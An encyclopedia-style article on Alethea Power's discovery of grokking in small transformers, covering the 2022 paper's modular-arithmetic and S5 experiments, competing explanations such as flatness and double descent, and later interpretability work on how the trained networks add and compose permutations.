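# Alethea Power and the discovery of grokking in neural networks

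## Power's path to the discovery and public account of it, 2020 to 2022

Grokking, also called delayed generalization, sometimes occurs when researchers train a neural network, which is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The network first learns to answer all of its training examples correctly while still failing on examples it has not seen. Much later, with no new data, it answers the unseen ones correctly as well. Alethea Power, then at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, led the team that named the effect in January 2022. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported it in very small networks learning tables of arithmetic.

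The delay surprised people. By the usual measures, the network had nothing left to learn from its examples, and most practitioners would have stopped training it. Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun, a doctoral student at Rice University who works on the theory of deep learning, called the effect "very counterintuitive" in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. In Quanta Magazine's April 2024 article *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, who studies how networks generalize, credited the result with prompting a good deal of further research.

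### Learning, memorizing and overfitting

Before training a network, researchers usually divide their data into a training set, from which the network learns, and a validation set, which they use only to test how well that learning carries over to new cases. Power explained the division to a general audience in a 2022 talk, whose transcript Girl Geek X (2022), an organisation that runs events for women in technology, later published. Power compared the training set to classroom teaching and the validation set to a series of pop quizzes. Unlike a pupil, the network retains nothing from a quiz, so researchers can reuse the same questions five minutes later.

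Researchers track accuracy and loss on each set. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Loss is an error score that also reflects the network's confidence. A common version is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7 on that question, and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. Training uses loss because it changes smoothly with the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), so calculus shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce it. One round of these adjustments is an optimization step. If the network gives increasing probability to its wrong answers, validation loss can rise while validation accuracy stays low and flat.

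In a successful run, both losses fall together. In overfitting, the training loss keeps falling but the validation loss starts to rise, because the network has learned details of the training set that don't apply to other data. Power gave the example of a network learning addition from a set that happens to contain more even numbers than odd ones. It may learn to favor even answers, which improves its training score but doesn't help it add. Networks learning mathematics often did worse. They memorized individual examples without learning the rule behind them, and so had perfect accuracy on the training set and zero on the validation set. Power compared such a network to a child who knows that the reply to "six plus four" is "ten" but has no idea how to add.

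Engineers therefore tend to stop training once overfitting sets in. This saves computing time and in most settings does no harm, but it also means that few people would have seen what happens to a badly overfitted network after a hundred or a thousand times more training.

The networks in the 2022 paper were small transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another, so how the network processes a token can depend on the tokens before it.

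The best-known tasks in the paper come from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 11 + 3 = 2. Power's team used 97 instead of 12, so 90 + 10 = 3.

Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. With the settings that Power and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the usual software shrinks each weight by a thousandth per step. Without a push from the training examples, a weight would lose almost two thirds of its size in a thousand steps. The rule favours solutions with small weights, and it plays a large part in later explanations of grokking.

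### From server repair to OpenAI

Power came to this work late, from a background in engineering. *Alethea Power Resume* lists a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics from the University of Georgia (2000) and a master's in philosophy of mind from the University of Edinburgh (2008), with a dissertation on neural networks that represent human concepts. Power's jobs, however, involved keeping large computer systems running. At Facebook, from 2009 to 2013, Power designed and wrote FBAR, a system that repaired failing servers without human help. By Power's own figures, it eventually managed 450,000 machines and did the work of 600 engineers. Power built a similar service at Zendesk, a customer-service software company, and Girl Geek X (2019) lists Power as a site reliability engineer there in July 2019.

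In *Starting from Scratch* (2020), a blog post written at the beginning of the move into the field, Power traced an interest in AI to hearing a father's retellings of science fiction at about the age of seven. Power wrote in the same post that, despite the Edinburgh dissertation, they had not studied machine learning, had no doctorate and felt intimidated. By Power's account, this changed at a dinner that OpenAI hosted in 2019, where a recruiter explained that the company required neither a degree nor a background in AI.

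Power applied to the OpenAI Scholars program and was a scholar from February to July 2020. According to OpenAI, the program gave people from underrepresented groups a stipend and a mentor while they studied deep learning and produced an open-source project. Power's mentor was Christine McLeavey (Christine Payne on OpenAI's page), a pianist who had been in the program's first round. As a scholar, Power learned the basics of deep learning, built and trained a transformer, and taught the other scholars a class on how transformers work.

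### Looking for grammar inside GPT-2

In this project, Power tried to find where GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, handles English grammar. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks represent and process information. Power's reason for doing it, given in the write-up *Looking for Grammar in all the Right Places*, was that deep learning systems "have a huge impact on our lives" even though most likely nobody knows how they work. A person who writes ordinary software knows the plan behind it, but in deep learning the computer produces the program from mathematics and data that a person supplies.

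Power began the project by taking sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical and working out the grammatical pattern of each. Power then gathered sentences with the same patterns from several months of web pages, producing three collections of roughly 126,000 to 333,000 training sentences each. Two were labeled with parts of speech, one coarsely and one in detail. The third was labeled with syntactic dependencies, the roles words play in relation to one another. In "I enjoyed this project!", for instance, "I" is the subject and "project" the direct object.

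Next, Power replaced the last part of GPT-2, which predicts the next word, with a small single-layer classifier that predicted each word's grammatical label. Training changed only the classifier's weights, so if the classifier did well, the information it needed must already have been present in the numbers GPT-2 passed to it. Power repeated the training with a classifier on top of each of the model's 12 layers in turn, and once directly on the embeddings, before any layer had acted on them.

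For syntactic dependencies, the classifier improved with each layer up to layer 5, where it trained fastest and reached its lowest loss, and then got worse in later layers. Parts of speech were easiest to identify at layer 3. It makes sense that this happens earlier, since a word's part of speech is often clear from the word alone, while its syntactic role depends on the words around it.

The decline after layer 5 led Power to suspect that the first half of the network deals mainly with the words coming in and the second half with the word about to come out. To test this, Power shifted every label one place to the left, so that at "I" the classifier had to name the role of "enjoyed", a word the model had not yet received. The loss stayed high through the first half of the network and was lowest at layer 8. It was higher overall than for incoming words, as expected, because many different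 words could come next. Power took the result as convincing evidence for the two-halves idea. It is good evidence about where the information is easiest to read, but a classifier of this kind cannot show by itself that GPT-2 uses that information.

The second half of the project addressed that question more directly, by removing parts of the model. Power first tried a shortcut from earlier research, which uses calculus to estimate how much the loss would change if an attention head were turned down slightly. The estimates did not closely match the actual effects of removing heads one at a time. A slope measured at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component entirely. Power therefore relied on removal, recording how much the loss changed without each head for 30 common sentence structures, then removing more and more heads in search of the combination that gave the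 lowest loss. Similar structures needed similar sets of heads, simpler structures needed fewer, and many grammatical roles seemed to depend on very few.

These experiments used shortened versions of GPT-2 with Power's classifiers on top. They identify the heads that the classifiers relied on, which may not be the heads that the full model needs to write grammatical English. Still, the check on the shortcut was careful work for a first project by someone who had entered the field a few months earlier. Power brought the same curiosity about the inside of a network to the arithmetic experiments that followed.

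### The forgotten run

After the program, Power received three offers from within OpenAI and joined a team that was trying to teach neural networks to reason and do mathematics. The fullest account of what happened there comes from the talk Power gave on 14 September 2022 at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, titled "If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again" (Girl Geek X, *OpenAI Girl Geek Dinner 2022*, 2022).

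One of Power's colleagues was training a network on a mathematical task. As usual, it reached perfect accuracy on the training data but failed on examples it had not seen. The colleague then went on vacation and forgot to stop the run. A week later the network was still training, and it had learned the task. "One day we got lucky," Power told the audience, "and by lucky I mean forgetful." The team recreated the effect many times on a wide variety of tasks. To check that a bug was not causing it, they also rewrote the program from scratch, and the new version showed the same behaviour.

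The 2022 paper presents the effect as a finding about small datasets and doesn't mention the vacation or explain how anyone came upon the effect. Quanta Magazine retold the story in 2024, quoting Power as speaking at "a conference in San Francisco", but the event was a networking dinner for about 120 guests, where OpenAI was also recruiting. The magazine added that automatic testing had alerted the rest of the team to the unexpected accuracy, which Power did not mention in the talk. Neither version names the colleague. The story is plausible and nothing contradicts it, but it rests largely on one participant's recollection, in a talk meant to encourage people to keep trying. Other groups have since reproduced the effect on purpose, so the scientific result doesn't depend on the story.

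Some of the talk's phrasing is also stronger than the paper's. Power told the audience that "this never happens in neural networks". The paper cites earlier research on double descent, in which the validation loss falls, rises and then falls again, and describes this pattern as one practitioners consider unusual. The improvement was new in how late it came and how complete it was. Power also described the turn as an "aha" moment, which fits the accuracy curve, though researchers later found that the change inside the network is gradual.

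The name comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which "grok" is a Martian word for understanding something so thoroughly that the observer merges with it. When the team looked inside a network that had learned addition modulo 97, they found its representations of the numbers arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Power described the network as having become the knowledge it was trying to acquire, and thought the word "grok" fitted almost literally.

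### Public views and later record

Power's other public remarks on AI are few, and the clearest come from the close of the same talk. While urging the guests to apply for jobs at OpenAI, Power called it a humanitarian organisation, with a legal and financial structure meant to ensure that AI benefits everyone "instead of just a small number of rich people in Silicon Valley". Power argued that this mission required a wide range of perspectives, so an unusual background made an applicant more valuable to the company. Power had already expressed this view of who should work in the field in the 2020 blog, hoping that watching a beginner learn in public would give others courage. The remarks do not address how governments should regulate AI or how dangerous it might become, and no later statement by Power on AI safety or governance has been found.

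Power is also listed as an author on two of OpenAI's large collaborative papers. One is *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which presented Codex, a model that writes computer programs. The other is the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), according to the references in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024). The author lists do not show which part of the work was Power's.

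No first-hand source has been found that confirms Power left OpenAI or gives a date. The latest firm evidence of Power working there is from September 2022, when the organisers of the dinner listed Power as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. The GPT-4 report credits Power six months later, but such papers often credit people who have already left.

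## What the 2022 paper tested and found

Power and colleagues gave their networks a task that amounts to filling in the blanks in a table. Each row represents a symbol a, and each column a symbol b. The cell where they meet holds c, the result of a ∘ b, where ∘ is a fixed operation such as addition modulo 97. The researchers trained the network on a random selection of cells and used the rest as the validation set.

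The network receives an equation as five tokens: a, the operation sign, b, the equals sign and c. Each number is a single arbitrary symbol rather than a string of digits, so nothing in the input marks 12 as close to 13 or as twice 6. The paper includes one small table in English, Hebrew and Greek letters so that readers can try to guess the rule as the network must, using only how the symbols combine.

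Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. Others used S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. The basic S5 table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells. The order of the two elements matters in S5. For example, swapping the first and second objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

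The transformer had two layers, a width of 128 (the length of each embedding), four attention heads per layer and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings. The team usually trained it using AdamW, a common method for updating weights, and a weight decay of 1. OpenAI released the training code.

A version of the paper appeared eight months before the 2022 version that most people cite. It was accepted at the Math-AI workshop, *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*, held online on 7 May 2021 as part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's *Accepted Papers* page lists it as number 20, with "Grokking" already in the title. Harrison Edwards is first among the five authors there and Power second, while the 2022 version lists Power first. The paper was a poster at the workshop;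 the *Schedule* (2021) lists three contributed talks, none of them about grokking. The *Call for Papers* (2021) limited submissions to four pages plus appendices and treated them as non-archival, so authors could still publish the work elsewhere. Later papers date the discovery to either 2021 or 2022.

### Division modulo 97

The paper's best-known run used division modulo 97. Dividing a by b in modular arithmetic means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b. For instance, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which wraps around to 1. Since b can't be zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells. The team trained the network on half of them.

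The network's training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the hidden half of the table before step 100,000, and validation accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. At the paper's standard batch size of 512 examples per step, the network would go through a training set of this size about once every nine steps, so by step 100,000 it would have seen each example about 11,000 times.

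The paper plots this run on a logarithmic time axis, which makes the late rise look abrupt. The rise took several times as many steps as the period before it.

In this run, the network generalized without weight decay. Several later explanations of grokking rely on a pressure toward small weights, which usually comes from weight decay. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) repeated the division experiment in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* and saw the same delay. Their standard weight decay was a hundred-thousandth of the value Power's team normally used.

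### Less data, longer delay

The network takes much longer to generalize when it trains on less of the table. Power and colleagues measured the median number of steps until validation accuracy first reached 99% on S5. When the training set held around 25 to 30% of the table, removing another percentage point of the table from it increased the median by 40 to 50%.

These increases compound over the five steps from 30% to 25%, so removing 720 of the 4,320 training examples makes the network take roughly five to eight times as long (1.4⁵ is about 5.4, and 1.5⁵ is about 7.6).

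The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set got smaller, since there was less to memorize. Nearly all of the extra time needed to generalize from a smaller set came after memorization.

Training a network on less data usually leaves it less accurate, however long it trains. Within a certain range of dataset sizes, these networks still reached 100% accuracy but took longer to do so. The team found a similar steep increase in training time on every task its networks could learn. It noted that extra computing time could therefore make up for missing data, and suggested checking whether the same holds for other kinds of data.

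Power and colleagues found that long delays were typical for all the operations, but only when the training set was close to the smallest one from which the network could generalize in the steps they allowed. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose much more closely together, so someone who had trained these networks on most of the table might never have noticed the delay. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a critique of how researchers study puzzling results like this one, describes the same pattern in later work, where the effect generally becomes less extreme as the dataset grows.

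### Which operations the networks learned

The team compared about a dozen operations, training networks on different fractions of each table for up to 100,000 steps and averaging three runs. Networks tended to need less data for operations where swapping a and b leaves the answer unchanged. They needed less for addition than for subtraction, and less for a² + ab + b² than for a² + ab + b² + a.

Power and colleagues thought this might be partly due to the transformer, which can learn a symmetric operation by ignoring which symbol came first. Symmetric tables also contain less to learn, because a ∘ b and b ∘ a have the same answer. Once a network learns this, it can fill in many of the hidden cells from matching cells in the training set.

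The network needed about the same amount of data to learn subtraction and division, although division seems harder to people. The two tasks are almost the same for the network because multiplication modulo a prime number p, with zero left out, is addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabeled.

When p = 5, the nonzero numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each is a power of 2: 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, and 2³ = 8, which wraps around to 3. You can multiply two of these numbers by adding their exponents, which wrap around at 4 because 2⁴ = 16, which wraps around to 1. For example, 3 × 4 = 12, which wraps around to 2. Adding the exponents gives the same answer, because 3 + 2 = 5 wraps around to 1, and 2¹ = 2.

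A network that receives arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two versions, although a person would see multiplication in the first and addition in the second. Similarly, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, except when the number being divided is zero.

Networks also generalized on less regular operations. One was division when b is odd and subtraction when b is even, so a network had to handle the same symbol a in two unrelated ways depending on b. On a³ + ab² + b, however, networks memorized the training set and failed to generalize, even with 95% of the table to learn from. Power and colleagues comment that the data is effectively random to such a network.

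That failure covers only the first 100,000 steps. A longer run might have succeeded, since the division run without weight decay needed nearly ten times as many steps.

### Weight decay, noise and wrong answers

The researchers used S5 to test which changes to training let a network generalize from less data. They varied the step size, added random noise to the weights or to the updates, and tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also compared updates based on the whole training set with updates based on small random batches.

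Weight decay helped generalization most, more than halving the amount of data needed compared with most of the other interventions. Every method fitted the training set perfectly within about 10,000 steps, so these differences did not show up in training accuracy.

The team also tried a form of weight decay that pulled the weights toward their random starting values instead of toward zero. This helped too, though not quite as much. The team concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains part of the benefit of weight decay but not all of it.

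Noise also helped, including the noise from small batches. Some networks generalized without any noise or weight decay, but only when trained on a large share of the table. Generalization also happened only when the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, fell within a range spanning about a factor of ten.

In another experiment, the team put wrong answers into the training set. It chose as many as 3,000 training equations at random and replaced their answers with answers from other equations, leaving the validation set unchanged.

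With up to 1,000 wrong answers in the training set, the networks learned every one, reaching 100% training accuracy in about the usual time, and still generalized from nearly as little data as before. If the training set were half of a 97-by-97 table, 1,000 equations would be about a fifth of it. Larger numbers of wrong answers shrank the range of training fractions from which networks could generalize.

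The authors took this as further evidence that the networks had far more capacity than they needed to memorize the whole training set. Limited capacity therefore cannot be why they find the rule.

### Circles and clusters in the weights

To get some idea of what the successful networks had learned, the team looked at the output layer, which holds a list of weights for each possible answer. They plotted these lists as points on a flat picture using t-SNE, which generally places similar lists close together.

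The circle in the addition network appeared when the team joined each number to the one 8 higher. Because 97 is prime, steps of 8 reach every number before returning to the start: 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 96, then 7, 15 and onward. The network had learned that the numbers wrap around, although the symbols it was given did not indicate this.

The picture for S5 showed clusters of reorderings that also matched known mathematics. Each cluster was a coset, which is formed by combining one fixed reordering with every member of a set in which any two members combine to give another member. The set here had ten members.

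The patterns appeared in only some networks and were clearer in those trained with weight decay. They show that the weights reflect the structure of the problem, but not how the network calculates an answer. Other researchers later worked that out for modular addition.

### The flat-minimum conjecture

Power and colleagues measured the delay but only conjectured about its cause. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, which adds noise to the updates. They suggested that this noise might drive training toward flatter or simpler solutions, which generalize better. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Earlier research on other networks had found flatness to be one of the better predictors of generalization.

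In a first check, reported in an appendix, the team trained networks on S5 from different random starting points for a fixed number of steps, by which point about half had reached high validation accuracy. The team then measured how sharp each solution was. The rank correlation between sharpness and validation accuracy was −0.80, where −1 would mean the sharper of any two networks was always less accurate.

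This is a strong correlation, but the paper's significance level implies only about twenty networks, all trained on the same operation. The authors called the investigation preliminary and the result suggestive. The correlation also doesn't show whether flatness leads to generalization or merely accompanies it.

Later experiments have partly settled that. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tracked a related measure while training networks on modular arithmetic and found that solutions became much flatter just as generalization began. When they pushed networks away from flat solutions, generalization came later, even on image tasks that do not normally show grokking. They concluded that flatness is potentially necessary for generalization.

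Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, used a training method that seeks out flat solutions to test whether flatness is enough for generalization. In 180 runs on modular addition with this method and no weight decay, the networks reached the flattest solutions in the study, but none generalized. Of 200 runs with weight decay, 99% generalized, although their solutions were sharper on average. When the method was combined with weight decay, networks generalized up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the training set.

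Harwani also computed every update from the whole training set, which removes the batch noise in the original conjecture. So in these networks, flatness could speed up grokking but not cause it, and batch noise was unnecessary. The implications for the original division run are less clear, since it had no weight decay and still generalized.

### Grokking and double descent

The paper also discusses whether grokking is a new effect or a case of double descent, which was already known. According to the traditional view, a model with too few adjustable numbers misses the pattern in its data, and one with too many overfits. A plot of error on new data against model size should therefore be U-shaped.

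In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues showed that the curve of error against model size often continues beyond the U. Error peaks around the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example, then falls again in larger models, typically below the lowest point of the U.

In one experiment, they trained a simple model on 10,000 images to recognize handwritten digits. With 10,000 adjustable features, it fitted every image but was useless on new ones. With more features, its accuracy on new images improved dramatically. Their explanation is that a model just large enough to fit the data has to use a contorted solution, while a larger one has many possible solutions, including smoother ones with smaller weights, which common training methods tend to favor.

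OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes the same shape over training time, with a regime in which training longer reverses overfitting. The validation loss in the division run looks much like this, rising from about step 100 until about step 100,000 and then falling.

Power and colleagues nevertheless thought grokking "might be distinct". The second fall in loss came very late, in some experiments tens of thousands of passes through the data after the training loss first became very small. They also saw the loss get worse and then recover, while accuracy never dipped.

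Davies and colleagues disagreed about accuracy. When they plotted their division run on a logarithmic scale, they found a small early bump, which is also visible in the 2022 paper but not mentioned there. It appeared because the network had quickly learned that zero divided by anything is zero. That rule covers one row in 97, enough to raise accuracy from about 1% to about 2%.

Accuracy on the other rows then fell below chance. Each answer occurs only once in each of those rows, so an answer the network memorized from one cell is wrong for every hidden cell in that row.

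Davies and colleagues argue that grokking and double descent are the same process. In their account, a network first learns quick rules that work on new data, then memorizes, and finally learns a slower pattern that generalizes well and that training favors. In grokking, the quick rules barely help on new data, so the early improvement is easy to miss. They predicted that delayed generalization would also appear with larger networks, not just with longer training, and found this when they varied the width of transformers learning division.

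*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also places grokking and double descent in a single framework, and predicts that double descent with growing model size should occur only when training data is scarce.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) give newer evidence that similar curves can have different causes. They separately tracked the internal representations a network builds and the final layer that turns them into answers. On tasks including modular addition and S5, the representations improved gradually throughout the apparent delay in generalization, while the final layer remained biased toward the training examples. In one case of double descent over training time, the representations had instead deteriorated and the final layer had become poorly matched to them, which the researchers attributed to an unusual training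 recipe. This single example does not rule out a shared cause in other cases.

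## Taking the trained networks apart, from 2022 on

Power and colleagues showed that a network trained on modular addition arranges the numbers in a circle, but they did not show how it adds them. Neel Nanda worked out the calculation in 2022. According to AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, Nanda had earlier studied language models at the AI company Anthropic. He took up grokking independently while on holiday because the puzzle interested him.

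His approach was mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a trained network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input) to work out which algorithm it runs. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published the first results that August in an online post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda, Lawrence Chan, Tom Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt gave a fuller account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

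They worked mainly with one network, a single-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the table, about 3,800 of the 12,769 cells, with the same weight decay that Power's team normally used. After the attention heads, the data pass through 512 neurons. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The network soon fitted its training set, and generalized after about 10,000 steps.

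### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 11 is at 330° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network needs no separate step to wrap around, because angles repeat after a full turn.

A network stores an angle as the position of a point on the circle, given by the angle's cosine and sine. For a number a, these are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to 112. This step is easy for the network because each number has its own embedding, which training can set to any values.

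The next step uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

In the clock example, 11 has cosine 0.87 and sine −0.5, while 3 has cosine 0 and sine 1. The cosine of the sum is therefore 0.87 × 0 − (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.5) × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87, which are the coordinates of the point at 60°. The attention heads and neurons do the multiplication, which is the hard part for a network that otherwise mostly adds.

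Finally, the output layer gives every possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 2, gets a score of 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network separates them by running the same calculation at several frequencies and adding the scores. The main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency puts the numbers around the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that nearly ties at one frequency usually scores poorly at others. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer totals 5, and the number one above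 it totals about −2.

The algorithm also explains the circle in the 2022 paper. As Nanda and Lieberum point out, plotting the sine against the cosine at a single frequency always gives a circle. Neighbours on Power's circle differed by 8, as they would with a frequency of 12 modulo 97. Adding 8 to a number would turn its point by 96/97 of a full circle, leaving it one place from where it started.

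### Checking the algorithm against the weights

Nanda and colleagues looked for traces of the algorithm throughout the network, since the network could have been getting the right answers another way. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves at 56 frequencies, and in embeddings without special structure, all 56 would probably have similar strength. Only six had noticeable strength in this network's embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

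For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in output. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The signals these weights picked up from the neurons closely matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as the identities require.

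Removing these waves gave the best evidence that the network relies on them. Taking any one of the five frequencies out of the final scores made the loss much worse. Taking out everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the network's computation was slightly hurting its performance. Removing the ten waves from the neurons' combined output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

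This is unusually thorough evidence for a claim about what a neural network computes, though Nanda has said that some details of even this small model are still unexplained.

### Two measures and three phases

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could follow how it developed during training. They defined two progress measures, which are computed from a network's internals and can change before its behaviour does.

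Restricted loss is the loss calculated using only the five key frequencies in the final scores. It shows how well the general algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training set after removing only those five frequencies from the scores. It shows how well the network could do from memory, because memorized answers should be spread thinly across all the frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them.

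Together, the measures divide the main run into three phases. Each update used the whole training set, so each epoch in the paper is one optimization step.

- **Memorization, steps 0 to 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss stays high. The network isn't yet using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400.** A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. Training and validation loss hardly move, but excluded loss climbs and restricted loss begins to fall. More and more of the network's correct answers on the training set come from the general algorithm.
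- **Cleanup, steps 9,400 to 14,000.** The network loses what remains of its memorized answers, its weights shrink sharply, and validation loss suddenly drops.

Validation loss stays high through the second phase because the memorized part still contributes bad scores for cells the network has never seen. Nanda was surprised that a network could move from one solution to the other without getting worse on its training set. The paper attributes the move to weight decay, one of several competing explanations for the delay.

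The general algorithm had been forming gradually for about 8,000 steps by the time of what Power called the "aha" moment. The change wasn't perfectly even, though, since restricted loss fell faster once validation loss began to drop. When a reader of the 2022 post asked Nanda about "aha" moments in people, he replied that the shared name might be only a vague analogy. He doubted that people learn by staring at the same few examples until they suddenly understand.

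*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely in grokking. It also notes a limitation, which is that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could identify the frequencies that mattered only once training had ended, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

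### The clock and the pizza

Other researchers soon found that a network can add in a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 59. The standard one used Nanda's algorithm, which they named the clock. The other had its attention fixed to give every position the same weight. Multiplying two inputs together is difficult without adjustable attention, and this network learned a method that avoids this multiplication.

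The network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points. For 11 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between the points at 330° and 90° lies in the direction of 30° from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Midpoints for the same sum all lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line a midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

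The scores for an answer c under the two algorithms are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.5 for 11 and 3. The distance is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross, so the network can't distinguish their sums. It compensates by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

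There is good evidence for the pizza. When the researchers isolated single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, against about 75% for the clock formula. They also trained many transformers with attention set at different points between fixed and fully adjustable. Networks with more adjustable attention tended to use the clock, though wider networks switched to it only at higher settings. Some networks seemed to combine the two.

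Neither algorithm accounts for all the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34.31% had embeddings that met the team's strict test for circles. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was about 6% to 12%. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the team left detailed study of those networks for later. The percentages are a poor guide to how common circles are in ordinary networks, because the team deliberately varied attention and width over a broad range, but they do show that taking one network apart doesn't reveal how another solves the same task.

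### Two accounts of the same S5 network

Nanda's algorithm used angles, which have no obvious connection with reordering five objects, so S5 was a harder test of whether the algorithm belonged to a wider family. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that it did. Each reordering can be represented by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. According to the paper, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by how closely the product matches the matrix for c.

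For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda's algorithm is a special case. In the main S5 network, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Other networks used different sets, or learned them in a different order. The authors called this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a general method but differ unpredictably in the details.

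In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same network design, which has a single layer of neurons and no attention, and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to cosets, such as the set of all reorderings that put a given object in a given place. They found no sign that the neurons multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number.

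A neuron can test whether object 1 ends up in place 5. It receives one number that depends on where one reordering sends object 1, and another that depends on which place's object the other reordering moves to place 5. Training tunes these numbers so that their sum is zero when the two places are the same, meaning that object 1 ends up in place 5, and nonzero otherwise. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings. The networks also used other families of cosets.

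Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets two reordering results share can produce scores that correlate with the ones from matrices, so most of the earlier evidence fits both the coset account and the matrix account. To distinguish between the two, the team altered 128 trained S5 networks. A neuron outputs zero for any negative total, so by itself it misses half of the cases in which the two numbers fail to cancel. If the coset account is right, neurons that output the size of the total regardless of sign should work better. With that change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict. Reversing the sign of only one of the two numbers destroyed the cancellation, and accuracy fell to zero.

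These interventions support the coset account of what the neurons do. Power's S5 plot is consistent with it, since the plot's clusters were cosets of a ten-member set, and some of Stander's networks had neurons for cosets of a set of the same kind, the ten symmetries of a pentagon. But the plot can't settle the dispute, because it came from a larger network with attention and showed only output weights, which should reflect the structure of S5 under either account.

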